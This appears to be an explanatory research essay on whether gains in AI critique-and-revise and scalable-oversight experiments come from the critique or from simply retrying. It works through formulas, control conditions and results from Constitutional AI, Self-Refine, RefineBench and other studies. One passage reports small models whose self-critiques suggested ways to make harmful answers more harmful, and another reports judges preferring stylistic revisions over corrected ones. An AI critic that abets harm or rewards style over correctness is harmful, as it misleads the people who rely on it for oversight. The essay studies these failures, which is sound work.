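# Critique or second attempt: what produces the gains in AI oversight experiments

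## What a second attempt adds by itself, and how to measure it

In a critique-and-revise loop, a language model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the model reads the comment and answers again. The critic may be the same model, another model, a person, or a program such as a test suite. Developers use these loops to improve output, to produce training data and to check work that people struggle to check by hand. The usual measure of success is the score after revision minus the score of the *first answer*, which the model produced before any critique, retry or revision.

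That subtraction credits the critique with every effect of the second pass. The model also got another random draw, more computation, a longer prompt containing its earlier attempt, and often a test or a judge to decide which answer to keep. Any of these can change the score, regardless of what the critic wrote. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, argues that a loop using extra samples should get credit only for what it achieves beyond the same number of uninformed samples. In one of Verma's experiments, a small code model that saw its failed program and the test output, with up to eight retries, solved 12.2 percentage points more tasks than it did with a single attempt. The same model gained 18.3 points when it was simply given the original question again.

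The difference matters for AI oversight because a critique there is meant to give the supervisor information they lack. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of giving good feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques that would help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the approach to computer code. The case for debate is similar. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the hope is that opposing arguments bring out information that helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answer. If the gain in such an experiment came only from the second look, the supervisor learned nothing from the critic, and the method offers no protection on tasks where a second unaided look would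 also fail.

### A retry needs a selector

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent. If we discard its first answer and keep a second, accuracy is still *p*. *Blind resampling* means asking the same question again without showing the model its earlier attempt or giving it feedback. It can improve average accuracy only through a *selector*, which is whatever picks the final output. The selector can be a test suite, a vote, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), or just the rule "take the last one", which adds nothing.

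A perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Two tries then fail only if both are wrong, so accuracy becomes

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

or 0.84 when *p* is 0.6. With *N* tries the expression is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, a quantity known as coverage.

A *majority vote* takes the most common answer among independent samples and needs no checker. With three samples, the vote is right when at least two of them are:

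$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 3p^2-2p^3$$

This gives 0.648 for *p* = 0.6 but only 0.352 for *p* = 0.4, because a vote strengthens whichever side the model already leans to. (The formula counts one right answer against two different wrong ones as a loss. A tie-break would rescue some of those cases.)

Real checkers mostly lie somewhere between these two. Let a checker wrongly reject a share *r* of right answers and wrongly accept a share *a* of wrong ones. The system keeps the first answer if the checker accepts it, and otherwise takes the second answer unseen. There are two routes to a right result. Either the first answer is right and the checker accepts it, or the checker rejects the first answer, rightly or wrongly, and the second is right:

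$$p(1-r)+\big[pr+(1-p)(1-a)\big]\,p$$

For *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, the result is 0.54 + 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.696, so even a checker that passes half of all wrong answers adds almost ten percentage points. The gain over *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *a* − *r*), which is positive exactly when the two error rates, *a* and *r*, add up to less than one, so checking by coin toss (*a* = *r* = 0.5) gains nothing.

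Models that check their own work can make too many errors for a retry to help. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. When checking answers, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones. These two error rates sum to slightly more than one, the point above which a retry lowers expected accuracy. A single retry at those rates would have lowered accuracy only slightly, but GPT-4 kept rejecting its answers until the process ended on a later, worse guess. Accuracy over 100 problems fell from 16% to 2% with self-critique. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, GPT-4's error rates as a checker were 15% and 19%, and self-critique raised accuracy from 40% to 55%.

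More tries do not cure a lenient checker. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate when a system draws *N* answers and submits one at random from those the checker accepted. It approaches a ceiling equal to the share of accepted answers that are right, which in the notation above is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

Accuracy with the example checker therefore levels off at 0.54/0.74, about 73%, however many tries are allowed. (Iyengar's selector gives no answer when the checker accepts nothing, so at two tries it scores 0.680, slightly below the 0.696 of the rule above.) Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit in code generation with unit tests as the checker. Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed the tests, and for many of these models unlimited resampling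 could not match one attempt by a strong model.

All these formulas use a single *p*, but real question sets mix easy questions with near-impossible ones. In the data that Iyengar analyses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With more tries on the same benchmark, this share (the coverage) climbs to 98%, while the accuracy of a vote levels off near 43%. A vote can even lower accuracy. If a model always solved half the questions and solved the other half one time in five, its average accuracy would be 0.6, but a vote of three would score 0.552. An experimenter therefore cannot compute the value of a retry from average accuracy and has to run the retries on the same questions.

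### Verdict and diagnosis

A checker that outputs only "right" or "wrong" was enough to produce every gain above. A written critique usually contains that *verdict* and also a *diagnosis*, which says what is wrong or how to fix it. Saunders and colleagues trained models on these as separate tasks, judging whether an answer has flaws and describing a flaw in words. An experiment that compares a full critique with no retry mixes the effects of the verdict and the diagnosis.

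*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* also separated the effect of feedback from the effect of a second attempt. It replaced GPT-4 as checker with a program that never errs, and varied the feedback after a wrong answer from none to a list of every error. The loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds and kept all earlier attempts in the prompt. Blind resampling repeated the original question until the checker accepted an answer. The figures are percentages of 100 problems solved. The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, and the last column is Blocksworld with its vocabulary disguised.

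| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Blind resampling, 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Blind resampling, 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Verdict and first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Verdict and all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Majority vote of 15 | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

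In three of the four columns, diagnosis made no visible difference, and the checker plus enough guesses account for nearly the whole rise. The exception is Blocksworld, where scores with the bare verdict and with the first error differed by 27 points. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), an earlier study of plan generation, found no significant difference between bare verdicts and detailed feedback, so even within planning, the effect of diagnosis seems to depend on the setup.

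Elsewhere the diagnosis produces nearly all of the gain. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for Chinese grammar correction and compared its full critiques with a version cut down to a verdict, either "Incorrect; please try again" or "The answer is correct". They measured performance with F0.5, which combines the share of the model's edits that were right with the share of needed edits it made, and gives more weight to the first. An untuned model scored 19.03 alone, 18.50 with only the verdict and 46.44 with the full critique. Part of that gain comes from instruction in the task itself, because the critic had trained on some 253,000 critiques built from reference corrections and suggests specific changes. When the revising model had also trained on corpora from the same sources, the full critique raised its score only from 52.48 to 54.46.

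The kind of error message matters too. *FMC* (2025), which translated competition mathematics into formal language, also gave the arm without feedback a second try. After a failed formal verification, 4 second tries passed with the error message and 3 without it. The authors suspect that the model could make little use of the verifier's structured output. When a translation failed the check that it kept the problem's meaning, the message clearly helped, and overall accuracy rose by 10.52%.

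Being told only that an answer is wrong still gives a model information it can learn to use. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models with no feedback beyond phrases like "Let's try again" after wrong answers and improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. The phrase doesn't identify the mistake, but giving it only after wrong answers requires an answer key.

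### Four conditions and what their differences mean

Once the earlier attempt is in the prompt, the second answer is no longer an independent draw. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits the outcome into two rates, the probability *k* that the model keeps a right answer right and the probability *m* that it corrects a wrong one. If the first answer is right with probability *p*, accuracy after revision is *pk* + (1 − *p*)*m*. If the model resamples without seeing its first answer and the last answer is kept, *k* = *m* = *p*, so accuracy stays at *p*. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same split to repeated rounds. If the rates stay constant, accuracy settles at *m*/(1 − *k* + *m*), regardless of the initial accuracy.

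Methods with similar final scores can differ in how many errors they correct and how many they introduce. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), a model began with 124 right answers out of 200. Unfiltered feedback corrected 5 errors and introduced 3, for a total of 126 right answers. Scoped feedback corrected 1 and introduced none, and a generic request for review corrected 2 and introduced 1, so both ended with 125. These counts are too small to rank the methods, but they show why a study should report corrections and new errors alongside the final score.

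To separate the causes, an experimenter can climb a ladder of four conditions on the same questions:

1. the first answer, with score *F*;
2. blind resampling, with score *B*;
3. a *placebo critique*, text that has the form and place of a critique but no information about the errors in this answer, with score *P*;
4. the real critique, with score *C*.

The total gain is then a sum of three differences:

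$$C-F=(B-F)+(P-B)+(C-P)$$

The *retry effect*, *B* − *F*, is the change from giving the model another attempt under the same rule for choosing the final output. The *exposure effect*, *P* − *B*, is the change from showing the model its earlier attempt and a revision prompt without an informative critique. The *content effect*, *C* − *P*, is the change from replacing a matched placebo with the real critique, with everything else the same.

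Suppose a model scores 50 on its first attempt, 62 on a blind retry, 58 on a retry where it sees its first attempt, and 64 when it also sees a critique. The total gain of 14 points combines a retry effect of +12, an exposure effect of −4 and a content effect of +6. A reader given only the first and last scores would credit the critique with all 14 points. The critique's content adds 6 points for a model that is already looking at its own attempt, but an operator who runs the critique loop instead of blind retries gains only 2.

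The same calculation can be done with the real scores in the table above if the verdict-only message is treated as the placebo. In Blocksworld, where the score rises from 40 to 87, retrying contributes +28 points, exposure −8 and the first-error diagnosis +27. In graph colouring, where it rises from 16 to 37, the contributions are +24, −2 and −1 respectively. With 100 problems in each domain, differences of a few points mean little.

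### What each control holds fixed

In *direct revision*, a model sees the first answer and is asked to improve it without a critique. The name follows the "direct refinement" of Saunders and colleagues. Comparing direct revision with revision after a real critique holds the earlier attempt and the extra try fixed. Any difference could still come from the critique's content, the mere presence of more text, or a hint in that text that the answer is wrong. In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) plan a comparison of this type for theory-revision tasks. Both arms allow one proposal and one revision under the same limits and selection rule, but the model sees the checker's account of the proposal in only one arm. There are no results yet.

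A placebo critique supplies the text that a plain second attempt lacks, and how well it works as a control depends on how closely it copies the real critique's form. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) showed small code models their failed program with either facts from the failed tests or the same number of bullet points listing generic requirements. The code, instruction and template were the same in both conditions, but token length, vocabulary and the density of numbers differed, so surface form could explain some of the difference in results. With the real facts, the models solved a net 15 more of 290 hard cases than with the placebo, but only tied with blind resampling, at 26 cases each. The facts helped, but exposure to the failed program cancelled the gain.

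Many placebo critiques still include the verdict that the first answer is wrong. The generic feedback in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reads "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." Subtracting the score under such a message from the score under a real critique isolates the effect of the diagnosis. With a neutral placebo such as "please review this answer", the difference would also include the effect of the verdict. When the first answer was right, however, the generic feedback is false and may lead the model to replace it with a wrong one. In Verma's experiment, retries happened only after a failed test, so even blind resampling used the verdict.

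*Shuffled feedback* is real feedback written for a different answer or task, so it keeps the style and rough length of a real critique but not its relevance. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses "placebo" for both this control and text with the error information removed, but the two can behave differently, because a critique of another answer may contain claims that are false of this one. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran both on writing tasks with the same first answers and the same revising model. They used no selector, so every revision counted. From a starting score of 72.33, direct revision gained 0.97 points, a generic critique 1.01, a shuffled critique 0.55 and the matched critique 2.78. The content effect is therefore 1.77 points against the generic critique and 2.23 against the shuffled one. The 0.46-point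 difference may come from harm by the irrelevant text as easily as from help by the matched critique.

Shuffled feedback can also remain relevant. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) showed small agents a failure that was not their own, but it was a variant of the same function call and shared most of its tokens with the right one. To avoid such leaks, Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, used an empty template instead of another question's output. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, an oversight study in which a weak model criticises a stronger one, reused critiques within a question. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the strong model gave at least one right answer in 16 fresh tries on 77.8% of prompts. Sixteen rounds of answer, critique and revision raised that to 90.8%, and a critique taken at random from one of the 16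 attempts at the same prompt still gave 88.5%. The critiques could contain advice that suits any attempt at the prompt, or the request to revise could equally have produced most of the gain. The experiment had no direct-revision arm, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A *matched budget* gives each condition the same number of attempts or generated tokens. This removes the advantage of producing more, but matching one quantity usually unbalances another. İşcan gave every arm four outputs and calls this a matched output-generation budget, because the prompts containing code were more than three times as long as the blind ones. In Jin and colleagues' study, each critique chain contains two answers from the strong model, and each baseline chain contains one. Comparing 8 critique chains with 16 fresh answers equalizes the number of answers but leaves out the critic's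 computation. In that comparison, the critique chains still lead on IFEval, by 88.1% to 77.8%. On competition mathematics, their lead of 90.0% to 86.7% becomes a deficit of 85.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem in 60.

### The order of the steps

The parts always sum to the total difference, but the size of each part depends on the order in which the experimenter introduces the changes. In an invented example, blind resampling scores 62, the earlier attempt alone 58, the diagnosis alone 61, and the two together 64. If the attempt is introduced first, it lowers the score by 4 points, and the diagnosis then raises it by 6. If the diagnosis is introduced first, it lowers the score by 1 point, and the attempt then raises it by 3. The attempt's effect changes from negative to positive because a diagnosis is hard to use without the answer it refers to. Ning and colleagues note more generally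 that the parts of such a sum need not be independent, and that the steps include any interaction between them.

By convention, the ladder adds the attempt first, so the critique gets credit for any gain that requires both. That order suits the question of whether to add a critique to an existing revision prompt. Testing whether the model should see its old answer at all also requires the fourth cell, in which the model gets the diagnosis without the attempt. İşcan ran that cell too, with a condition that listed the failed tests but withheld the program that had failed them.

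## Rewriting with and without a written critique: OpenAI's summaries and Constitutional AI

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic separately tested whether a model rewrites its answer better after a written critique than without one. Their models are several generations old, so the scores are no guide to what current models can do. The experiments are still the starting point for this question because each compared critique-based rewriting with direct revision as well as with the first answer.

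### Summaries rewritten from a selected critique

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, had models summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They fine-tuned each model on human demonstrations of every task in the loop, so the same network wrote and critiqued the answers. In the *critique* task, the model reads a question and an answer and describes a flaw. In *conditional refinement*, it also reads a critique and writes a new answer that addresses it. *Direct refinement* is their name for direct revision. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the setting was a video game, and the rewritten summary added that the game was Minecraft.

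The models also learned two yes/no judgments. "Critiqueability" is whether an answer contains flaws, and "helpfulness" is whether a critique is valid and useful. The probability that the model gave to "yes" served as a score for ranking samples, a procedure called best-of-*N*. Each arm of the experiment used it differently:

- For conditional refinement, the model wrote *N* critiques, kept the one with the best helpfulness score, and wrote one new summary from it.
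- For direct refinement, it wrote *N* new versions of the same first answer and kept the one with the best critiqueability score.
- For blind resampling, it wrote eight summaries from scratch and kept the one with the best critiqueability score.

Some first answers need no change, so in the main comparison a rewrite replaced the first answer only if it got a better critiqueability score. The researchers then measured how often each arm's output beat the first answer.

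With large models, both kinds of rewriting clearly improved on the first answer. With small models, both made little difference, and when small models had to keep their rewrites, the critique-based ones were exceptionally bad. Among large models, conditional refinement appeared to beat direct refinement, but only when the critique was the best of several. It roughly matched the best of eight fresh summaries, which took about the same computation. The best of eight direct rewrites looked stronger than either. Saunders and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy and conclude that critiques "may not be competitive" when computation is equal.

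They were mildly surprised that fresh answers did no better than this, since a rewrite sometimes has to start from a poor first attempt and a fresh answer does not. They guessed that, with a large enough budget, a mixture of fresh starts and repeated refinement would work best.

### Why selection is a source of gain

Selection can improve summaries, which vary in quality by degree, just as it improves answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose that the quality of a model's rewrites follows a normal curve with standard deviation *σ*, and that the ranking score has a correlation of *ρ* with true quality. Keeping the top-scoring rewrite out of *N* then raises expected quality by

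$$\rho\,\sigma\,e_N$$

where *e_N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal curve, about 0.56 for two draws and 1.42 for eight. With a mediocre score (*ρ* = 0.5), the best of eight rewrites is already 0.71 standard deviations better than an average one. The rule that keeps the first answer unless the rewrite scores better is also a selection, between two candidates.

Selecting a better critique improves the output only as far as the model acts on it, whereas selecting among finished rewrites acts directly on what the experimenter will score. That alone could explain why eight direct rewrites did so well. The advantage of a selected critique over a single direct rewrite also can't be due purely to the critique's content, because the critique was chosen from several using a trained judgment of helpfulness. The advantage disappeared when one unselected critique was compared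 with one direct rewrite.

These results still give some evidence that the content of a critique matters. As *N* grew, the rewrites based on critiques tended to improve, although the model still wrote only one rewrite each time. The difference was the quality of the critique it read, so the rewriting did respond to the critique's content. The refinement experiment had no placebo or shuffled critiques, either of which would have tested this directly.

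### How Constitutional AI revises an answer

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful outputs. In place of the labels, they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage, and critiques appear only in the supervised stage.

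1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to be harmless, receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for help in hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. A fixed request asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The model writes a critique, in this case that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
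3. A second fixed request asks for a revision. The model now advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The critique and revision repeat, four times in all. Each round uses a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
5. The researchers pair the original prompts with the revised answers and fine-tune a pretrained model on the pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The fine-tuning data contain the revisions but not the critiques, so a critique can influence the final model only by changing the revision. Bai and colleagues ran the loop on 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They scored the results with a preference model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would find less harmful. Harmlessness scores rose with every round of revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. The researchers judged that the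 first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later ones made minor improvements.

### "Are Critiques Necessary?"

Bai and colleagues tested the loop without the critique step, asking the model to revise its first answer directly. They used the same preference model to score revisions made with and without a critique. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored as more harmless. For large models, they report no noticeable difference in the text, though they describe the critiqued version as "always slightly better" in the graph's caption.

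In samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, some critiques were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. In an example in the appendix, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model condemns theft and suggests food banks in its first revision. It calls this answer perfect in its second critique, but rewrites it anyway, with small changes of wording. In its fourth critique, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation has not mentioned children, and it accordingly drops the legal point from the fourth revision. A revision request can therefore change an answer even when the critique found no fault, and a wrong critique can affect the content of the revision.

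Even without a critique, the large models were told what kinds of content to remove, so their result doesn't prove that models improve without being told anything. In the wifi example, the revision request was to "remove any and all harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". That is a verdict, since it implies that the answer contains something to remove, and the list of faults is a general diagnosis. The verdict was usually right, because the researchers had chosen prompts that were likely to provoke harmful answers. Skipping the critique removed only the comments on the particular answer, and for large models those comments added little or nothing to the general instruction.

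For small models, it is unclear why the critique arm scored higher. The specific diagnosis could have raised the score, but so could the critique request, which gave the model a second list of faults to look for, or the extra text generated before the revision.

Bai and colleagues do not report three controls that would have helped. Giving the small models a critique written for another answer would have shown whether the critique needed to be relevant. A neutral request, such as "improve this answer", would have measured how much the list of faults contributes. Fresh answers written with the principle in the prompt would have shown whether the model needed to see its first attempt. The researchers also did not fine-tune a model on the direct revisions, so the ablation compares the revisions themselves and not the assistants that would result from training on them.

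Bai and colleagues warn that preference model scores become less well calibrated at high values, and the revisions of large models would score in that range. Small differences between those scores are therefore hard to interpret in either direction.

Constitutional AI kept the critique step for two reasons: it may make the model's reasoning more transparent, and it may help models uncover subtler harms or unintended consequences. The experiment gives weak support to the first reason. The critiques were often wrong, and revisions scored about the same without them, so it is doubtful that they explain why the model changed its answer. The second reason remains untested, because improvement in a few subtle cases would hardly change an average over ordinary provocative prompts.

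### Later versions of the constitutional loop

No replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this ablation by removing only the critique and keeping the same principles and revision request. Researchers have rebuilt the critique-and-revision loop on newer models several times, but for other purposes.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran both training stages on Llama 3-8B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but a general helpfulness score also fell by 9.8%. The final model tended to repeat polite closing sentences endlessly, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revisions used for training. Every revision followed a critique, so the study measures the combined effect of the whole procedure.

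Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models of seven to nine billion parameters after suppressing their built-in tendency to refuse. The two models built on Llama produced much less harmful text after self-critique. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little. Their critiques often missed the harm, and some even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. The revision request included an instruction to refuse if the question itself was harmful, so any model could in principle have produced a safe revision regardless of its critique. Critiques that found no harm may have led Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 not to refuse, or the two models may have ignored the instruction anyway.
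Testing revision without a critique would have shown which explanation was right.

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constitution with articles of French criminal law. With GPT-5 as judge, four rounds of the original loop cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of harmful answers from 62.3% to 14.5%, while one round with the legal articles cut it to 3.6%. On two other models, the law-based version led by 8 to 10 points. But its revision request also differed, ruling out anything that could encourage harm, even in fiction, and asking for an empathetic tone that redirects the user toward something useful. This change may account for much of the lead, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the legal critique.

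*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the missing comparisons. The model has all the principles in its prompt when it writes the first answer. It then rates that answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and if any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and a revision. This process improved conformity with the principles beyond what the prompt alone achieved, and it mainly reduced rare, serious violations. A model can therefore improve its answer by checking it against rules it has already read. However, the experiment does not show what the written critique adds, because the model produces the critique and the revision in a single step, and the ratings already serve as a verdict on which answers to revise.

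The baselines in *RedDebate* (2025), a study of debates between models about safety, are the closest match to the 2022 ablation. They include a single answer, revision without guidance, and self-critique under written rules in the style of Constitutional AI. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for two groups of three small models on HarmBench, which consists of openly harmful requests, and CoSafe, where the harm is hidden in a dialogue.

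| Condition | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Direct revision | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-critique under written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |

On HarmBench's openly harmful requests, revision with rules and a critique was far safer than unguided revision. On CoSafe, it was worse than both unguided revision and a single answer. More than nine in ten first answers on CoSafe were already safe, so revision had few errors to correct and could make many good answers worse. The large gain on HarmBench still doesn't settle the 2022 question of whether a written critique improves revision. The request for direct revision in *RedDebate* included no rules, whereas Anthropic's did, so the difference of 17 to 29 points combines the effects of the rules and the critique.

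### Criteria without a critique

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for another purpose, does separate the rules from the comments on a particular answer. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from mathematics to law essays, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria. An answer passes only if the grader, GPT-4.1, finds that it meets every item. The researchers tested 34 models, all from 2025 or earlier, over five turns. In "self-refinement", the model gets no feedback and may revise its answer or stop. In "guided refinement", it is told after each turn which items it failed.

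Unguided revision changed scores by only −2.5 to +2.6 points over five turns. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%, compared with 20.8% without it. Small models gained less, and Llama-3.1-8B ended at 30.1% even with guidance.

Good diagnosis doesn't explain this whole difference, because the feedback comes from the same checklist that the grader uses, so a guided model also learns what it is being graded on. In a further condition, Lee and colleagues showed two models the complete checklist but not which items they had failed, which helps separate the two effects. The figures are the percentage of problems passed.

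| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 5 | Llama-3.1-70B, turn 2 | Llama-3.1-70B, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Direct revision | 30.7 | 31.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Revision with the full checklist | 70.7 | 75.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Revision with the failed items | 76.4 | 94.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

After one revision, the checklist alone accounts for 40 points in both models. Telling the model which items failed adds about 6 points for Gemini and subtracts about 2 for Llama. One would expect this pattern if the revision request contained most of the useful content in Anthropic's loop. A comment on a particular answer adds much less once the model has been told what the reader wants.

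The comment helps more over several rounds. By turn 5, naming the failed items adds 19 points for Gemini and 21 for Llama compared with giving the checklist alone. The grader gives a new verdict each turn, while a model with only the checklist has to find its remaining failures itself. When Lee and colleagues included only half of the items in the feedback, models fixed most of those and made little progress on the rest.

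Direct revision may do so poorly partly because the model doesn't fully attempt the problem again. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn. It mostly checked that its earlier answer looked consistent instead of trying another approach. *RefineBench* has no blind-resampling arm, so its results don't show whether a fresh start would have done better. Some models did improve without guidance in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

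### Fixing the user's problem and pleasing a judge

A checklist makes success easy to define, but ordinary conversation doesn't come with one, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared revisions made with and without user feedback. In both conditions the model saw the faulty answer and got nearly the same instructions, so the comparison is between revising with informative feedback and revising directly.

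They ran it on two kinds of material. For the first, a model planted an error in a good answer to one of 500 hard prompts, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a vital step, and wrote a short complaint that a user might send. For the second, the researchers took real complaints from records of conversations and kept those that would apply to any user with the same question. The large reviser was Gemini-3-Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B. Gemini-3.1-Pro judged the results in two tests. In one, it read the complaint and decided whether a revision had addressed it. In the other, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and chose the better answer or called a tie. All figures are percentages.

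| Measure | Planted errors, large | Planted errors, small | Real complaints, large | Real complaints, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without feedback | 86.3 | 49.2 | 70 | 26 |
| Issue resolved with feedback | 95.6 | 80.8 | 89 | 53 |
| Judge prefers revision without feedback | 37.8 | 34.3 | 55.4 | 51.8 |
| Judge prefers revision with feedback | 27.2 | 51.2 | 32.5 | 35.0 |

Feedback resolved more issues in all four settings. In three of them, the judge nevertheless preferred the revisions written without it.

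That preference is not necessarily a mistake, since a reviser that finds the error unaided may also improve other things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the issue and the revision without it had not. On real complaints, the judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of these cases for the large reviser and 54% for the small one. On planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

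Their explanation is that models struggle to judge what they cannot fix. The errors that Gemini-3-Flash could not fix were also hard for the closely related Gemini-3.1-Pro to detect, whereas Gemini-3.1-Pro easily detected most of those that the much weaker Qwen3-8B could not fix. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, its accuracy on the same kind of case was 13 points lower than Gemini's. In revisions made without feedback, a larger share of the changes were also stylistic, such as changes to tone and formatting, and a judge that misses the error has little besides style to compare.

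Adding another revision did not remove the bias. The researchers took the large model's revisions that still contained the error and revised them again, either with or without feedback. Both arms now had two revisions, so they used roughly the same amount of computation. The judge preferred the answers revised twice without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the second revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked the corrected answer 34.2% of the time.

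On a smaller set of prompts, the researchers also used the planted errors to vary how much the feedback revealed. With the small reviser, saying only that the answer was wrong raised the resolution rate by about 10 points over direct revision. Pointing to the problem added another 6 points, and supplying the fix added another 15. Each step added roughly 3 points for the large reviser. But when the planted error reversed cause and effect, telling the large model only that the answer was wrong lowered its success from 84.8% to 79.6%.

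The evidence from planted errors is much firmer than the evidence from real complaints. The automatic measure of resolution agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the kappa was only 0.24 on real complaints. The resolution test on real complaints also favours the informed arm by design, because it measures whether a revision did what the complaint requested, and only that arm had read the complaint. The size of the gain for real users is therefore uncertain, and so is the exact rate at which the judge erred on their cases.

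These results matter for interpreting the null result of 2022, because Bai and colleagues scored revisions with a preference model that did not see the critique, like the judge that chose between answers without seeing the complaint. If critiques had helped large models remove harms that the preference model could not recognise, its scores would not have shown it. But a better measure might also have found little improvement. User feedback often gives the model information it lacked, such as that the code does not run, whereas Anthropic's critic was the same model that had written the harmful answer, and many of its criticisms were wrong.

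## Self-Refine and Reflexion against repeated sampling at equal cost

The best-known critique-and-revise loops, Self-Refine and Reflexion, date from 2023 and work through prompting alone. Both did much better than a single answer, but they generated several times as much text. Later studies tested whether a model would do better by generating the same amount of text as fresh answers and taking a majority vote.

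### The original claims

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) prompted a single model for an answer, then for feedback that points to a specific fault and proposes a concrete change, and then for a rewrite that follows the feedback. The feedback and rewriting repeat for up to four rounds. The model sees all its earlier attempts, and the last version is the output.

Self-Refine's average gain was about 20 percentage points across seven tasks and three OpenAI models. The largest gain was for GPT-4's dialogue replies, where the first replies won 25.4% of head-to-head comparisons and the rewrites won 74.6%. Two equally good sets would have won 50% each. On mathematics, where the score is the share of problems solved, the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its math solutions was that everything looked good.

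Madaan and colleagues also varied the feedback. When ChatGPT rewrote programs to run faster, it succeeded on 23.9% of them in one attempt, 24.8% with rewriting but no feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5% with specific feedback. The generic feedback serves as a placebo critique, so the content of the specific feedback accounts for 1.5 of the 3.6 points gained. The effect of content was much larger when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, where outputs scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback. Even so, in a third of the successful rewrites that the researchers read, the feedback was partly wrong.

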